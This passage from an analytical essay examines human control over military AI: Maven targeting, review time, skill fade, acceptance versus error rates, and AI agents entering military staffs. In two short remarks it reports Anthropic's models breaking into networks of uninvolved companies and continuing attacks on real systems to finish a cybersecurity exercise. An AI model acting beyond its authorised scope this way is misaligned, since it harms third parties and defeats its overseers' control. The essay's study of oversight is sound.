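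The July and September accounts also imply different failures. If the platform displayed warnings and officials skipped them, people relied on the machine too little, and a rule that blocks a strike until someone clears the warning would help. If Maven showed no warning and staff took that as reassurance, they made an error of omission, a kind that the West Point experiment could not measure and a blocking rule would not prevent. Both could have happened, on different screens or in different offices, and only the full findings could settle what occurred. No public statement by officials establishes that an AI system selected the school as a target by itself.

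### Approval at high tempo

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The House's bipartisan Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held the hearing. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human-rights groups, research institutes and a university, but none from the Defense Department, so the hearing did not test the criticism against the military's evidence.

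Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the witnesses, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence on a target, and that mistakes will follow. He added that a design flaw can easily have outsized effects because machines do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

A small staff using Maven may have too little time to check each target thoroughly. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an Army corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If twenty people each worked twelve hours and divided 1,000 targets among them, they would have about 14 minutes per target. That may be enough to confirm that a file is complete, but probably not to compare ten years of satellite images. Central Command has far more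 than twenty people, though, and its staff could review fixed targets long before the first day of the war.

The military argues that the software speeds up decisions without removing human judgement. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise and make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". US policy already calls for human judgement over the use of force. In Albergotti's account, military lawyers scrutinise fixed targets, and people review them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If reviewers notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare images pixel by pixel.

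The strength of this defence depends on what commanders do with the time they save. Suppose a team needs five hours to assemble a target file and one hour to check it, and software cuts assembly to five minutes. The team could now check each file for nearly six hours, or keep the one-hour check and approve more than five times as many targets. Both choices keep a human in the loop, but only the first improves the check. Feldstein thinks commanders have used the speed mainly to carry out more strikes.

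The Minab case gives critics limited support on this point. The school seems to have come from a list that people had reviewed for years, so a lack of time on the day does not explain why the file was wrong, though speed may explain why nobody checked it again. Early reports made a similar charge about an AI system called Lavender, saying that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve its targets. Kahn and colleagues consider this probably incorrect. In their reading, Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the important human decision was where to set the threshold, and a stricter threshold would have changed more than a longer look at each name.

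### Skills that nobody practises

Having time to check a machine helps operators little if they have forgotten how to do the task themselves. Hawley calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". The crew still sits at the console and has authority to fire, but cannot use that authority effectively.

Civilian research gives some idea of which skills fade. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental work that the computer normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This suggests that a battery officer who returns to manual work after a year will still be able to operate the console, but is more likely to have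 lost the habit of asking whether a track makes sense.

In a larger and more recent example from medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. The fall took only months and may reflect a loss of skill. However, the study, which covered 1,443 patients, did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences among the patients may explain part of the fall.

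Practice can prevent some of this. A battery could have the officer classify every tenth track before the machine's label appears, and work entire shifts by hand in quiet periods. This takes time and probably reduces accuracy somewhat on those tracks. It also shows the commander whether the officer could take classification back, which adaptive allocation otherwise assumes. Junior analysts who have only approved files, and never compared old and new satellite images themselves, may need such practice most.

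### Acceptance and error

Armed forces can easily collect data on reliance, because software logs each recommendation that operators accept. Such data can show that a crew ignores a useful tool, or that two crews use the same tool very differently, but they are poor evidence of whether a machine is fit for a function.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
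| Wrong ones that the officer rejects | 12 | 10 |
| Sound ones that the officer rejects | 38 | 40 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
| Errors that get through | 8 | 90 |

If officers accept recommendations from two machines equally often, that doesn't show that they trust both equally or that both deserve trust. Surveys of trust and tests of willingness to delegate also don't show whether trust is deserved, and neither does the growing confidence that some operators reported during the Air Force's DASH 3 trial.

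A commander needs to know a machine's error rate at a function, under conditions like those she expects, to justify giving it that function. To justify relying on a human check, she also needs to know how often people catch the machine's errors and how often they reject its sound advice. In the table, the officer catches more than half of classifier A's errors but also rejects 38 sound recommendations. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on whether rejecting a sound recommendation causes a short delay or lets a missile through.

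Airports measure how well screeners detect weapons by adding images of fictional ones to X-rays of real luggage. A force could plant known errors in exercises in the same way, such as an old photograph in a target file with no warning attached. If officers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the commander could estimate their detection rate at 60%, though it could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. She would need to repeat the test for each function and at wartime speed, because people who catch most errors at three targets an hour may catch few at thirty.

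Exercises cannot replace checks on real strikes. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without that check, he said, a force cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. The number of targets struck is not enough to judge this, because it includes mistaken strikes, such as a missile hitting a school because of wrong coordinates.

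## Social integration: whether humans always keep a part

Officers who turn launcher keys, review target files or check strikes afterwards take part in decisions that machines have largely prepared. Abbass concludes that people will always keep some part of this kind, however sophisticated AI becomes. He doesn't set his argument out formally, but it has roughly these steps:

1. AI operates within a social system, in which it has to interact with people and with other AI systems.
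2. Integrating AI into that system requires a relationship of some kind between it and people.
3. A relationship involves interaction.
4. Therefore, people will always take an active part in some decision loops that influence what AI does.

### From a relationship to a part in the decision

Military software operates within a social system, since people pay for it, install it and deploy it. After that, it may need little human involvement. An uncrewed submarine could spend three months exchanging data only with other machines, and people might be involved only at its launch and recovery.

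If an AI system counts as integrated only when it has a working relationship with people, then the claim that integration requires a relationship is true by definition. But an army could still deploy systems that are not integrated in this sense, and a system can affect people it has no working relationship with. During cybersecurity exercises, for example, Anthropic's models broke into the networks of companies that had no such relationship with them.

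The largest gap in the argument is that people can interact with an AI system without taking part in its decisions. When the battery's radar queries an airliner, the airliner's transponder answers, but nobody on board has any part in deciding whether the battery fires. Abbass's argument requires a relationship in which people have some influence, and the presence of AI among people doesn't guarantee one.

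His conclusion is also weaker than "always" suggests. In his abstract, he puts the word in quotation marks and adds that people will be in or on the loop, but he concludes only that they will take part in "some" loops. In his example, the passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination, but the car should avoid a sudden obstacle by itself because a person could not react in time.

A theatre commander could end up in the passenger's position if she orders her forces to keep a strait open for 30 days and software chooses which ships to escort, which coastal radars to strike and how many interceptors to save. She has taken part in a decision that influences all the others, so Abbass's conclusion holds, but she has no control over who is killed. The conclusion would still hold if the software had drafted three aims and she had picked one.

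People can take part in some decision about every AI system without taking part in every decision that matters. Only the latter would guarantee control, and the responsibility argument depends on something close to it. Abbass seems aware of this, because he treats whether humans should control AI as a question of when and how. A commander who can change the aim on the third day, and have the software stop what it is doing, keeps much more control than one who can choose the aim only at the start.

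### When AI has the senior role

Abbass thinks function allocation alone cannot describe advanced AI, because a list of functions shows who does each task but not what each party intends or who supervises whom. He gives the example of a robot that teaches a child multiplication. The child does every calculation, so the arrangement looks like manual control, the lowest level of automation on Endsley's scale, even though the robot supervises the child.

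Abbass describes such cases using five roles that the researcher Jean Scholtz identified for people who work with robots. He assumes that AI could hold these roles too. The last column below applies this reversal to an imaginary headquarters.

| Role | What its holder does | Abbass's example with AI in the role | AI in the role at a headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Guides the work and makes high-level decisions | Guiding a pilot, to manage air traffic controllers' workload | Deciding which question intelligence officers should answer next |
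| Operator | Controls low-level actions | Controlling an artificial limb | Giving each officer one small task at a time |
| Teammate | Works jointly, advises and delegates | Planning together with people | Exchanging criticism of draft plans with the planners |
| Mechanic | Corrects faults | Adjusting a patient's insulin | Finding and correcting a tired officer's mistakes |
| Bystander | Changes the surroundings so that others can work | Clearing land mines ahead of troops | Filtering messages before officers see them |

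The bystander's role may matter most in a headquarters, even though it looks the most modest. If software reduces 5,000 messages a day to 50, the general still makes every decision, but she bases it on the 1% that the software selected. Roles can also run in both directions at once, as when a general supervises software that in turn operates her staff.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, imagine an American headquarters where machines come close to directing the officer in charge, whereas in the minotaur forecast they direct the troops. One system reports a drone swarm over the Baltics with 98.7% confidence, but jamming prevents the lieutenant colonel on duty from checking with troops nearby. Another system has already drafted strike orders, reassigned air defences and filled in a notice to NATO. She has 60 seconds to authorise the strike. She still has execution authority,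 but the software has set the question, the options and the deadline.

A milder reversal occurred in a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. Early in the game, one team asked a planning assistant that ran GPT-4o for ideas, and its plan ignored resource limits. The team noticed the flaw thirty minutes in, but one member still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Nobody had appointed the software as supervisor, but the team in effect gave it that role by letting its first answer anchor their thinking. Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and the model is now old. A newer model might have accounted for the resource limits, but a team that consults it first could still anchor on a plan with other flaws.

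In another exercise that month, neither the students nor the software raised Taiwan while planning a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Wilcox and Metcalf draw a much broader conclusion from this, that generative AI cannot, by its design, reason about situations without precedent. One exercise with one model can't support that, especially since the students missed Taiwan too.

### What a machine teammate would have to do

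Equal teamwork is harder than either kind of supervision because each party has to adjust to the other. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) describes what a machine would need for such teamwork, dividing the ten challenges into four groups.

To share goals with its team, a machine has to enter a "Basic Compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to work together. Each party puts the team's aims above its own short-term ones and gives notice before dropping out. The machine must also be able to negotiate goals when the situation changes, and planning software must treat every plan as provisional.

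Teammates need to predict one another. The machine must model what people intend, behave predictably, make its status and planned actions obvious, and interpret the signals people give. These demands can conflict with adaptability. If software keeps adjusting to an officer's working style, she may stop adjusting to it because she no longer knows what it will do.

People must be able to redirect the machine as priorities change. Klein and colleagues favour policies, which are limits on the machine's behaviour that people can change without rewriting its code. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already named two basic requirements, that people can see what a machine is doing and will do next, and that they can redirect it.

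The machine must help direct people's attention to what matters and limit the time and effort spent on coordination. During an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a shared display, but the brigade commander couldn't tell from it whether one of his staff had seen the event, so he did an aide's work and telephoned to check. Aircraft automation has a similar fault when it corrects for ice on a wing without alerting the crew, who are then unprepared to take over when it reaches its limits. A simple alarm tends to sound too early or too late.

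Klein and colleagues expected that machines might eventually join teams as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and missing nuances. In 2019, Abbass still considered an AI that could work as an equal teammate "technologically distant from today". Researchers had not solved how to infer a person's intentions even in simple tasks with robots. He added that removing people from the team would not solve everything, because negotiation among machines is mostly intractable, meaning the computing time it needs grows impractically fast.

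That last point was never a strong reason for pessimism. Finding the best possible agreement may take too long, but human staffs don't find it either and settle for one that everyone can accept. Abbass also acknowledged that most of the challenges could be solved in a limited setting, and much of the staff work that armed forces have since given to AI is limited in this way.

### Agents in military staffs by late 2026

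Armed forces now use AI agents. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes an agent as a model equipped with tools, memory and planning loops. An agent can carry out a series of steps towards a goal instead of only answering a question.

Most American military personnel have access to such software through GenAI.mil, a portal the Pentagon opened in December 2025 that offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok for office work and other tasks. A senior official said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a higher figure, so officials were presumably counting different things.

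Users have also built their own agents. The Pentagon counted 100,000 earlier in 2026, and Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page, puts the total at more than half a million. Neither number measures how many agents people still use, or for which functions. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* that a Pentagon task force is streamlining workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps.

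Staff work has changed less than one would expect from the usage numbers. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), who has been a staff officer at the Pentagon and the White House, finds his colleagues doing essentially the same work as their predecessors in 1956. He divides it into five stages: a task arises, somebody assigns it, an officer analyses it, the officer produces a paper or briefing, and the staff follow it through. If this takes 20 days, including four for analysis and writing, software that cuts those four days to half a day still leaves a process of 16.5 days. Canter also warns that if some offices automate and others don't, teams that depend on each other will fall out of sync.

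Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer, and by October it had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the agents train in an isolated test environment before people let them work on the Army's network. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, but in October all the work still had a human in the loop. Agents are also moving closer to targeting, and Tucker (2026) notes continuing concern about their power and governance in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*.

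Some researchers would rebuild headquarters around AI agents. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) argues that headquarters have grown to handle more information, with diminishing returns and too many people to coordinate. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, by Jensen and Strohmeyer, compares three designs for smaller staffs (Networked, Relational and Adaptive) and finds the Adaptive one the most effective and resilient. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, and the Pentagon's AI office supported the research.

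In their proposal, people verify the agents' recommendations and take control if the networks fail. A small staff would struggle with the second task. If 20 people and their agents replace a staff of 200, a network failure leaves those 20 people to do the work of 200. A force could keep reserve staff, but would then lose some of the saving.

### Which challenges current agents meet

Agents built on language models have largely overcome the literal-mindedness that Klein and colleagues expected. They can discuss a goal in ordinary language, suggest changes to a plan and revise it with a planner, which covers much of goal negotiation and collaborative planning. The Basic Compact is harder, because an agent must give up its immediate task when the wider aim requires it. Anthropic's models failed to do this when they kept attacking real systems to finish an exercise.

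Predictability has improved less. An agent can describe what it is doing at any moment, unlike the flight computers that baffled pilots, but its description can be persuasive and wrong, and its advice may change from one run to the next. Its successes also don't reliably indicate what else it can do. Nichols describes a model that completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, then twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved, a pattern an officer would not expect from a human colleague.

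In ordinary conditions, an officer can redirect an agent with a one-sentence instruction. It is much less certain that the agent will stay within limits that obstruct its task.

Managing attention may be the largest remaining problem. Some staff in the Iran campaign reportedly assumed that software was checking for outdated intelligence. A good human teammate would probably have asked who was checking.

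Speed also makes coordination harder. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. The agents check in with people daily, so at that rate each check-in would cover about three months of an officer's work, or roughly 60 working days. If a reviewer needed half an hour to check each working day's worth, the daily review would take 30 hours. People would therefore have to sample the work, rely on other software to check it, or slow the agents down.

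### Tool, teammate or subordinate

Writers who accept this evidence still disagree about what to call the machine. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to "teammate" because the word may mislead people about what software can do. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals.

The National Academies committee defends the term "teammate" by arguing that members of a team need to be interdependent, not equal. A soldier relies on a helmet, but the helmet does not adjust to what the soldier is doing. A rescue dog does adjust to its handler, and it can belong to a team without searching as a person would or having a person's authority. *Coactive Design* (2010) also treats interdependence as central to design. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, who interviewed 17 Australian Army officers for *From Tools to Teammates*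 (2021), expect autonomous systems to become team members in this functional sense, but only if soldiers choose to use them that way.

Shneiderman and the committee both want a human in charge, but they differ mainly over what designers should aim for. The committee thinks a human-AI team will outperform people or machines alone only if people can predict the AI, trust it appropriately, decide accurately from its input and control it in time. A designer who thinks of the software as an appliance could more easily overlook some of these conditions.

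Nichols rejects "tool" for a different reason. He wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates who receive a mission and an intent, qualify on realistic tasks and can continue when out of contact. He acknowledges that rank makes a person answerable but does not make software answerable, so the commander must own all the authority and risk. His experience comes from a hobby project in his basement, where agents look for underpriced computer hardware and a mistake costs him money but does not endanger lives.

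Suppose a staff has to keep a brigade supplied with fuel, and a bridge on the main route closes at two in the morning.

| Model | What the staff hand over | What happens at two o'clock | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculating routes on request | Nothing, until a planner asks for a new route | Noticing the problem, choosing a route and ordering the change |
| Teammate | Calculating routes, watching for trouble and raising it | The software wakes the planner and proposes a detour | Choosing the route and ordering the change |
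| Subordinate | Keeping the brigade supplied, within set limits | The software redirects the lorries and reports afterwards | The aim, the limits and responsibility for the result |

Treating the software as a subordinate saves the most time, but this is also the role in which it least resembles a person. A captain who has managed a difficult convoy can almost certainly read a road sign, but an agent that handles a hard task may still fail at an easy one. Wilcox and Metcalf add that mission command depends on mutual trust and on a commander's knowledge of her troops' morale, and that an agent cannot supply either in the way an officer does. They would keep AI as a servant of command.

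A force can use more than one model. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* proposes letting software advise, recommend or orchestrate, depending on the function, the level of command and the consequences. The company has an interest in selling all three, but the idea fits Abbass's view that an agent's freedom should match its ability. Staff might treat software as a subordinate for fuel deliveries, a teammate for intelligence analysis and a tool for anything that releases a weapon. The teammate's duty to raise problems is worth building into all three roles, since it gives the software no extra authority.

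Labels can also differ from practice. Eubank says his command treats each agent "just like a human operator", which sounds like the subordinate model, yet people still supervise all the agents' work. He plans to loosen the guardrails step by step. He bases them on what human operators have learned over the years, which may not cover mistakes that only an agent would make. If the governance board released every routine task, its members would still take part in decisions that influence the agents, so Abbass's conclusion would hold even when nobody was watching the network.
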